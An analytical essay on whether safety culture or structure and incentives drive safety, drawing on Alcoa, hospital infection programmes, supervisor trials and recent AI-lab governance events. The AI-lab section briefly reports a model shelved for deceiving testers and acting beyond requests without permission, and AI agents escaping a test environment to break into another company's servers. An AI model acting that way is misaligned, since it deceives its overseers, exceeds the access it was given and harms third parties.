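| O'Neill put safety first on the agenda of every meeting | Belief |
| He threatened to fire anyone who calculated how much money safety saved | Belief, backed by a penalty |
| Managers had to tell him about every lost-workday injury within 24 hours | Structure |
| He gave workers his home phone number in case managers didn't fix a hazard | Structure |
| Supervisors had to fix hazards that day, without waiting for next year's budget | Structure |
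| Plant managers who failed a safety audit had to explain it to the board, and those who failed two could expect to lose their jobs | Structure and incentive |
| He dismissed an executive who had hidden a serious incident | Incentive |

The threat over cost savings was meant to stop employees from seeing safety as a management scheme to save money. Some suspected at first that O'Neill was insincere. They could test this by calling him, and the rule about fixing hazards meant that their reports led to repairs, unlike reports at BP's Texas City refinery.

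The dismissal followed an incident at a plant in Mexico in which carbon monoxide overcame about 170 people. O'Rourke recounts in Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012) that a Benedictine nun told O'Neill at Alcoa's annual meeting that the company was hurting people in Mexico. O'Neill replied that this couldn't be true, because he would have heard about it within 24 hours. Investigators found that the head of the business unit had suppressed the incident. O'Neill fired him publicly, although the two were friends and the unit was Alcoa's most profitable. The 24-hour rule failed because it relied on managers to report honestly, and the dismissal gave them a stronger reason to do so.

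O'Neill's commitment to safety came first, but it reached Alcoa's plants largely through audits, reporting rules and the threat of dismissal. At most plants, then, culture change was probably more a result than a cause, which fits Andrew Hopkins's argument that structure creates culture.

Still, once the culture existed, it may have had an effect of its own. After Alcoa bought Reynolds Metals, its engineers found a carcinogen in the groundwater beside a closed plant in El Campo, Texas, where 125 families drank well water. The law gave Alcoa 60 days to report it, and a company lawyer advised doing nothing. At a meeting, someone asked what "the best company in the world" would do, echoing Alcoa's vision statement. Alcoa's staff started delivering bottled water the next morning, and O'Rourke told the chief executive only afterwards. The vision statement resembles the shared principle that David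 Kreps thought could guide people when no rule applies. But this is O'Rourke's account of his own good decision, and he knew what had happened to an executive who kept quiet.

Alcoa's rate stayed low after O'Neill left. He said in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Paul H. O'Neill, MPA* (2017) that it had recently been 0.07. But the audits and reporting system also remained, and when the rate rose slightly in 2000, his successor, Alain Belda, pressed managers to bring it down. So Alcoa isn't an example of a culture lasting without support from structure or incentives.

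### Did injuries fall, or only reports?

Managers who might lose their jobs over injuries have a reason to hide them. David Michaels, who ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for seven years, warns in *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance* (2024) that bonuses for low injury rates encourage under-reporting. He saw many managers discourage injured workers from reporting. He thinks O'Neill reduced this problem by giving out his phone number and publicly punishing managers who concealed safety issues.

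Years later, the general manager of an Alcoa plant in Australia told his safety manager not to report incidents. The safety manager called Alcoa's anonymous hotline. An investigator found 52 incidents that the general manager had left out of the records, including four serious enough that OSHA's rules required recording them. The general manager lost his job. This could mean that employees had come to expect honesty, or that the hotline worked. It could also mean that other plants hid incidents and nobody called.

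A company can also lower its lost-workday rate without hiding anything, by giving injured workers light duties instead of sending them home. Many US manufacturers seem to have done more of this in the 1990s. Between 1987 and 1999, their rate of cases with days away from work fell by 2.0, but the rate of cases with only restricted work rose by 1.4, so the combined rate fell just 12 percent. Ruser suggests that the cost of workers' compensation insurance and new state laws encouraged employers to bring people back sooner. O'Neill called it a "dodge" when hospitals moved nurses with injured backs to desk jobs.

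Something similar may have happened at Alcoa, where the average absence per lost-workday case fell from nearly five days to less than two. Injuries may have become milder, or workers may have returned sooner. But O'Rourke says Alcoa's total recordable rate, which includes cases that led only to restricted work, fell too. O'Neill also made foreign plants use OSHA's definitions, which raised their reported rates. Changes in reporting may therefore have exaggerated the improvement, but they probably don't explain most of it.

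Even an honestly reported injury rate can mislead, as it did at Texas City. Michaels notes that on the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, BP executives were on the rig to present an award for its low injury rate.

### Infections in intensive care

O'Neill also taught his methods to people outside Alcoa, including Rick Shannon, a doctor in charge of three intensive care units at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh. In one year, the units had 1,789 patients and 39 infections from central lines, which are tubes that doctors insert into large veins. The nurses discovered they had all learned different ways to prepare and care for the lines, and agreed on one. About 18 months later, by O'Neill's account, the units had one infection among some 1,800 patients. O'Neill expected other hospitals to copy this, but they didn't.

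A much larger program in Michigan, the Keystone project, combined a checklist of five practices, such as handwashing and using full sterile drapes, with efforts to change how staff thought and worked together. In more than 100 intensive care units, the average rate of central-line infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use.

The original study had no control group. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites later research suggesting that the benefit was probably real. Deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Keystone hospitals than at 364 others in the region, although deaths within 30 days did not. In a randomized trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the program improved faster than the general trend. But these studies tested the whole program, including sterile drapes and a good antiseptic, which prevent infections whatever the staff believe. The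 studies therefore can't show how much the cultural part contributed.

Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units in England joined Matching Michigan, a program that tried to repeat Michigan's success. The program added little that researchers could detect to an improvement that was already happening. The infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48, but the units joined in four groups at different times, and each new group started at about the rate the previous group had already reached. Infections that patients had picked up before entering intensive care, which the program didn't target, fell just as quickly.

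The infection counts were also uncertain, because a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. Among 17 units that researchers checked, the number of blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days.

England's result is only weak evidence that changing culture doesn't improve safety, because most units barely tried to change it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the program. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety surveys meant to start discussions among staff. The government had been promoting nearly the same technical practices since 2007, and one senior doctor said the only real difference was wearing a hat. Staff at 11 units credited the program with little of what they did, staff at five said it had reinforced earlier efforts, and staff at one said it had transformed their care.

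Staff in the transformed unit were shocked to learn how high their infection rate was. A senior doctor then had an experienced nurse watch each insertion and encouraged her or him to interrupt anyone who made a mistake, including senior doctors. The rate fell to zero. At another hospital, a junior doctor admitted to inserting lines with only gloves on, because a senior doctor did it that way and would make life miserable for anyone who objected. Both hospitals were under the same national guidance, so local norms clearly affected whether people followed it. But the transformed unit had also given the nurse new authority, which is a change in structure. One success among 17 units could also have had other causes.

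### Changing how supervisors talk

The psychologist Dov Zohar had a narrower aim, to change supervisors' everyday remarks. In his slides (Zohar, 2014), he contrasts "Take a break if you're tired" with "This job must be completed on time". Workers may learn more about how much safety counts from remarks like these than from a written policy.

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes an early trial in which supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they dealt with safety, based on repeated interviews with their workers. A later summary (Zohar, 2016) reports that safe behavior and earplug use improved. However, the supervisors' managers saw the same feedback and used it when talking to them. This gave the supervisors a new reason to please their bosses, so the trial changed their incentives as well as how they talked about safety.

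Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, came closer to changing only how supervisors talked. At a heavy-manufacturing plant with 364 workers, they randomly assigned 14 paired work groups to an experimental or a control condition. Over 12 weeks, each supervisor in the experimental condition had two feedback sessions on how well they combined safety and production in conversation. The feedback came from seven to nine of the supervisor's workers, who described their most recent conversation with the supervisor. Supervisors in the control condition got no feedback.

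Safety climate and independent safety audit scores both improved in the experimental groups. The audits are the more important result because workers who hear more about safety will naturally say on a questionnaire that it matters more. Climate scores are also only moderately related to accidents. Since all the groups worked at one plant, differences in company pay or policy can't easily explain the result.

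This trial is the best evidence here that leaders can improve safety by changing what people say and expect, without adding bonuses or reorganizing. But workers who hear more about safety may also start to expect penalties for shortcuts, so incentives may not have stayed entirely fixed. The number of groups was also small, so a few unusually good supervisors could have affected the result.

The trial also can't show whether the effect lasted, because the final survey came only eight weeks after the feedback ended. It couldn't measure the effect on serious injuries either, because at a rate of two lost-workday injuries per 100 workers a year, a plant of that size would have only about one in eight weeks. Little other evidence fills these gaps. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) found only "a handful of studies"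 that had tested ways to improve safety climate, most of them aimed at supervisors.

### Why success stories mislead

Companies whose safety programs fail rarely publicize them, so published turnarounds overstate how well such programs work. Luck alone will produce some apparent successes. Suppose 200 plants each average 10 injuries a year, and all of them adopt a program that does nothing. If injuries happen independently, about 17 will still see their injuries fall by half or more the next year. The problem is worse if plants adopt programs after a bad year. A plant that normally has 10 injuries but has just had 15 has a 22 percent chance of at least halving that number the next year even if it changes nothing.

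Luck can't explain Alcoa's improvement, because the company had hundreds of lost-workday injuries a year when O'Neill arrived and kept improving for more than a decade. But Alcoa is still a selected example. Many chief executives say that safety comes first, and we hear most about those whose companies then became both safer and richer. By O'Neill's account, Alcoa's market value grew ninefold while he was there. If the share price had fallen, business students might never have heard of the company's safety record. Most of those in the audience when he spoke at Harvard Business School had already studied it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Treasury secretary talks values at HBS* (2002).

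A company can also look like a success for decades before it fails. Before he joined Alcoa, O'Neill studied the chemical company DuPont because it was good at preventing injuries, and DuPont sold safety advice to other firms. Michaels reports that DuPont's safety program later deteriorated, and got worse when investors pressed the company to cut costs. At DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, more than 20,000 pounds of a highly toxic chemical escaped. The fumes overcame one worker, three others rushed in to help without protection, and all four died.

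## What do events at AI labs show about culture and structure?

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are too few and too young for anyone to compare their accident records, so observers have to judge their safety cultures mainly by what the labs decide, such as whether to hold back a model that fails its tests. Since 2021, several labs have lost groups of staff, changed their ownership or come under sudden outside pressure. Each of these events roughly tests how much a lab's conduct depends on its culture rather than on its structure and incentives.

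### The founders of Anthropic

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If structure and incentives produce culture, Anthropic should have started to behave like OpenAI once it also needed investors and customers.

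According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's founders wanted to build AI carefully and use their example to push rivals into doing the same, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The founders had this idea before they chose the company's legal structure, and they wrote some of it into that structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and a separate trust elects directors to its board.

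But this account comes from a chief executive whose company markets itself partly on safety, and safety may not have been the only reason for the split. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision.

One early decision suggests that Anthropic's culture made a temporary difference. The company had a working version of its chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back, saying later that it had worried about setting off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November removed this reason for waiting, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Waiting may also have been easier because Anthropic was a small research company with little sales experience.

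Selection may have changed OpenAI too, since it became less cautious on average if its most cautious people were the likeliest to leave.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* describes the reason as a lack of candor. The board controlled the for-profit business and owed no duty to its investors. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered them jobs. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him gave up their seats.

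OpenAI's formal structure was the same on all five days, so it can't explain why the board failed to keep Altman out. Staff loyalty to Altman might explain it, but so might money. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Investors also wanted him back. Because loyalty, equity and investor pressure all favored Altman's return, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

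Almost everyone signed the letter, including recent recruits with less equity to lose, which is weak evidence for loyalty. But signing soon became the safe choice, because once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, anyone who stayed could expect to work at an empty company and hold worthless shares. As in Kets's model of a team, staying would also have made sense if employees had expected their colleagues to stay, but Microsoft's offer made leaving the less risky option.

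The episode therefore counts against a structural view in which whoever has the formal right to decide gets their way, but not against one that includes incentives.

It's also unclear whether Sam Altman's return to OpenAI was a defeat for a safety culture. The new board, which had a reputation to protect, hired a law firm that concluded in 2024 that he had been fired because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, who had voted to fire him and also had a reputation to protect, said that year that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

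More evidence came out in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a rival lab. The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* quotes a memo in which Mira Murati, then a senior executive, complained to Altman that "in practice our approach is do-everything and do it fast". Ilya Sutskever, another director who had voted to fire Altman, testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. The memo is better evidence than the testimony because Murati didn't write it for a court. But it describes a rushed workplace, which isn't always a dangerous one. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether these criticisms were right.

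### Departures and a new structure at OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of the OpenAI team researching how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the other co-leader, left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

Leike blamed culture, but some of his complaint was about resources. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, and Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. That is a budget problem, although whoever set the budget may have believed that safety could wait. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so he soon had a stake in OpenAI's reputation.

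Other departing employees had a reason to keep quiet. Vox reported that same month that under OpenAI's exit agreements, people could lose equity they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped this term and released former employees from it. Silence from people who left before then is therefore little evidence that they were satisfied.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed restructuring its for-profit business, which critics feared would end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had a say in the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the California attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit would "remain in control". The restructuring was completed that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft holds 27 percent, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with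 new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The Delaware Attorney General's office (2025) said it had aimed, among other things, to keep the safety mission ahead of financial interests.

OpenAI calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to in 2023, but the outcome supports Weissman. The attorneys general showed that outside legal pressure can preserve a formal structure. It will become clear whether the structure has any effect only if the nonprofit's board blocks something the business badly wants to do.

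### A canceled model and three dismissals

OpenAI was releasing models very quickly in September 2026, with three released that month and GPT-6.1 Astra due in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive in tests and went beyond what testers had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

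OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, although someone who thinks competition decides everything at AI labs would have expected a release. Customers don't want a model that lies to them or opens their apps without permission. OpenAI was also under scrutiny because in July a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The cancellation delayed OpenAI only briefly, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

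Still, OpenAI did refuse to release under pressure, which suggests that it had tests that could stop a launch and executives who would act on them. It doesn't show whether the decision came from written thresholds or people's attitudes. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so other labs may have made similar decisions, either to release or to hold back, that outsiders never hear about.

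Within days, news came out that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

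Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

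Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation, but the effect on OpenAI's culture depends more on what the remaining staff believe. Gibbons and Henderson's distinction between credibility and clarity applies here. If employees can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed, they may avoid all of them, even if OpenAI fired the three for a good reason. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could check this by comparing the number and seriousness of internal safety reports before and after October.

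The cancellation and the dismissals happened so close together that it makes little sense to call OpenAI's safety culture simply strong or weak. A lab can take its models' test results seriously and still make its staff afraid to discuss them with outsiders.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under an unusual structure, set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of stock.

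| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote at most |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

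Public shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit first. The structure gives much less protection from suppliers and competitors. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that the company has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. That is about six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for these leases, whoever elects its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

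Anthropic's trust resembles OpenAI's old nonprofit board, because its trustees have no financial stake but can replace most of the company's directors. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are a reason to doubt that the trustees could use this power against a popular chief executive. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the share sale, the trust hadn't filled all the board seats it controlled. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had the right in October to elect four of seven directors but had left one seat empty, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

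The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

Anthropic's structure makes a useful test possible in the future. The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. If Anthropic's conduct changes when its founders leave, while the trust still elects most of the board, that would suggest the founders mattered more than the trust.

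### Refusing the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic asked the US Defense Department for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the other in a 2–1 ruling that still stood in mid-November.

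Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, which is small next to its revenue. The designation threatened to cost Anthropic much more, because it affected whether defense contractors could use Claude. Anthropic kept to its position anyway, as one would expect if its leaders valued those two limits for their own sake.

Refusing may also have helped Anthropic's business. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days, and a reputation for principle helps a lab recruit. Investors still valued the company at more than $1 trillion in November. But Anthropic couldn't have been sure of any of this when it refused, so its later success doesn't show that it acted out of self-interest.

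Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which Altman said contained similar limits. The two labs faced the same customer over the same issue, but their incentives differed. OpenAI had just seen the consequences of Anthropic's refusal, and it stood to win the business that Anthropic lost.

### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said the company wanted better security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and that no incident had prompted the decision.

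The delay will do little by itself to slow AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues. Amodei also said that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

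What Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks is better evidence about its culture than how much time the world gained. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't check what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as routine.

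The delay is more surprising given the share filing a month earlier, from which Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. The timing made this easier, because Amodei announced the delay ten days after the share sale, and Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion from the sale (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). In September, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern about the speed of AI wasn't enough to make him delay the sale itself.

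Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, and it suggests the company's culture affects its decisions most when the sacrifice is moderate.

### Promises that labs have changed

Every leading US lab has loosened a published commitment or failed to keep one. The table gives one example for each.

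| Lab | Date | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | November 2024 | Let US defense agencies use its Llama models, although its policy barred military uses |
| Google | February 2025 | Dropped a 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
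| xAI | May 2025 | Missed its own deadline for a final safety framework, which it published in August |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Dropped a 2023 pledge to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind |

Of these changes, Anthropic's and OpenAI's matter most here because they weakened promises about how to handle dangerous models. Meta's and Google's concerned permitted uses, and xAI's was a delay of about three months.

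Five labs with different founders, owners and reputations moved in the same direction within 15 months, which is good evidence that they were responding to a shared pressure. OpenAI explicitly tied its change to what rivals might do. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) concedes that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom".

A lab may act more carefully than its written policy requires. Nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed its training. The pledge would have required it to stop when its safeguards fell short, whereas it could choose when to delay voluntarily. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about earlier changes of pace at Anthropic, asking for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

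The labs' leaders also agree in public more than their conduct would suggest. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did so more cautiously. Whether such agreement can change what the labs do depends on the payoffs. Axios compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so trust alone wouldn't slow any of them down. But if each lab would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, shared expectations could be enough to slow them all down.

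### Five labs that aren't independent

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show that voting control explains little about a lab's approach to safety, because it lets founders act on their own beliefs, whatever those are. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Google's founders hold a majority at its parent company, and Musk controls xAI. All of them are about as protected from outside shareholders as Anthropic's founders are. Yet xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the kind of safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish.

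Competitive position could also explain the difference, since xAI was trying to catch up and had more to gain by skipping steps. Google DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused. DeepMind would be a good test of whether a cautious group can keep its habits inside a large commercial company, but outsiders know less about its internal disputes than about OpenAI's.

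With so few labs, coincidences are hard to rule out. If two of the five labs share a feature, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two most cautious labs purely by chance. The labs differ in dozens of ways, so several features could easily match this way.

The labs also aren't independent cases. Google competes with Anthropic, finances it and bought about $10 billion of its shares in November. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike worked on safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and then Anthropic, so each move took safety expertise from one lab to another. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the matter, including chief executives, competitors, people in lawsuits and people who had just lost their jobs. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell, but it has a founder who left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

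Despite these problems, the episodes make some claims less believable. OpenAI's board had every formal power it needed in 2023 and still lost the dispute, so an observer can't tell from a governance chart who will win one. Commercial pressure doesn't determine every decision either, since OpenAI canceled a model and Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. The founding of Anthropic is the clearest case of culture shaping structure, while the weakened commitments fit the structural view best.

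None of the episodes can show whether a lab's culture would survive a long conflict with its incentives. Labs gave up six weeks of pretraining, one version of a model, and a contract worth about 1 percent of a quarter's revenue. Anthropic also accepted a sanction whose full consequences it doesn't yet know. A harder test would be a safety problem that kept a lab from selling its best model for a year while its competitors sold theirs.

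## How much weight should an assessor give to an AI lab's culture?

Regulators, investors and customers have to judge AI labs without seeing most of what happens inside them. A lab's culture can inform their judgment only if it affects what the lab does and outsiders can find out what it is like.

### Two positions

Some critics think assessors should treat AI labs as ordinary profit-maximizing companies. They argue that only big technology companies and investors can pay for the computing power a lab needs, and that these funders would be foolish to back a lab that might shelve a billion-dollar model for unselfish reasons. A lab whose founders care about safety therefore has to act like its rivals or fall behind. Its corporate structure offers little protection, because funders can move the computing power elsewhere and researchers will follow it. Its safety policies last only as long as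 its leaders want them to. In these critics' view, outsiders should therefore give little weight to good intentions and focus on legislation. They make an exception for technical safety research, because customers want reliable products.

This argument's main weakness is that competition doesn't dictate every decision. It eliminates labs that give up too much profit for too long, but a lab can survive many smaller sacrifices, just as badly managed factories can survive for years. Often nobody knows which choice will be most profitable, so executives have to rely on their beliefs. Funders also have less leverage over a lab whose founders control the votes. But the critics may well be right about large, lasting sacrifices, since no leading lab has yet made one.

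Others argue that culture has to come first. Audits help people who care about safety find what they have missed, but where people don't care, audits and standards turn into box-ticking. Fraudulent companies have passed audits, and carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. AI labs are badly placed to develop a safety culture because their researchers disagree about what the risks are. The worst harms are also rare or still in the future and would mostly fall on other people, so employees seldom see the results of a mistake. Checklists and drills build safe habits in other industries, but they work best for dangers that people already understand.

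One reply is that people can follow a rule without caring about its purpose, as many drivers did when seat belts became compulsory. An outside tester who tries to break a model's safeguards can also learn whether they hold, whatever the staff think of the test. But this depends on good testers and strict enforcement. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, warned that new laws, including an Illinois requirement for independent audits, will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously.

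Culture should count most where an assessor can't check a lab's conduct directly. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, so knowing the staff's attitudes adds little. But labs use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use, and it finished that testing only after a period of broad internal use. During such a period, outsiders depend on employees to notice and report problems. A good culture can't make up for a missing safeguard, since careful staff can't stop a theft that the lab's security system was never built to detect.

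### What an assessor can observe

An assessor can use six main kinds of evidence, some of which require the lab's cooperation.

| Evidence | What it measures | How easily a lab could stage it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff surveys | Safety climate | Easily, if the lab runs the survey itself |
| Interviews with people who left | Mostly culture | With difficulty, though it can pay people to keep quiet |
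| Handling of dissent | Culture and structure | Policies easily, actual cases with difficulty |
| Decisions that cost money | Culture and structure | With difficulty, but it can present a commercial decision as a sacrifice |
| Decision rights | Structure | Easily on paper |
| Pay and ownership | Incentives and structure | With difficulty in audited filings, more easily for private bonus plans |

A staff survey is cheap, but employees may not believe that it is anonymous, and managers may coach them if a good score matters to a regulator. Interviews reveal more but take much longer. *Leeds Building Society*, published by the FRC, Britain's corporate reporting regulator, describes an internal culture audit at a mortgage lender. Auditors interviewed about 200 people, or 15 percent of the staff, from the board to the branches. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes, for a total of about 200 to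 300 hours. A large AI lab could easily afford such an audit, but outsiders can't do one without the lab's permission.

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless an exit agreement stops them. They aren't a random sample, because unhappy employees are more likely to leave, and some now work for a competitor. An assessor can reduce this bias by contacting everyone who left in a certain period, instead of waiting for people to come forward, and by asking about specific events.

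How a lab treats people who raise concerns is better evidence than its whistleblowing policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought the record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. Some reviewers gave credit to companies with no reported incidents, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, while others thought there was little to evaluate. A lab where nobody complains may have few problems, or its staff may be afraid to speak up. An assessor with access to internal reports could pick some at random and follow each one from filing to outcome.

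A lab can easily put decision rights in writing, but they are hard to judge until someone uses them. The same reviewers criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. An assessor can ask when someone last used such a power and what happened to them afterwards.

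An assessor can infer little about employees' beliefs from pay and ownership, but both help in interpreting the other evidence. If the person who approves a launch earns a bonus for launching on time, a decision to delay is better evidence of that person's values than it would be without the bonus.

### Pledges and sacrifices

Evidence that a lab is careful is useful only if careful labs produce it more often than careless ones. Suppose 95 percent of careful labs would make a certain safety pledge, and so would 90 percent of careless ones. An assessor who learns that a lab made the pledge multiplies the odds that it is careful by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the odds were even, the chance that the lab is careful rises from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

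Suppose 30 percent of careful labs would accept a costly delay, compared with 10 percent of careless ones. If an assessor starts out thinking a lab has a 50 percent chance of being careful, seeing it accept such a delay raises that chance to 75 percent, because careful labs are three times as likely to accept one.

A delay is weaker evidence of a careful culture if it also helps the business. Suppose a fifth of labs have a commercial reason to delay, such as a fault that would annoy customers, and that these labs always delay, careful or not. Among the remaining labs, 30 percent of careful ones and 10 percent of careless ones delay, as before. Overall, 44 percent of careful labs and 28 percent of careless labs then delay, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.57. The table also shows the result when half of labs have a commercial reason. All the percentages are invented.

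| What the lab does | Careful labs | Careless labs | Ratio | Chance it is careful, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a safety pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Delays at a cost | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 75% | 43% |
| Delays, when a fifth of labs have a commercial reason | 44% | 28% | 1.57 | 61% | 28% |
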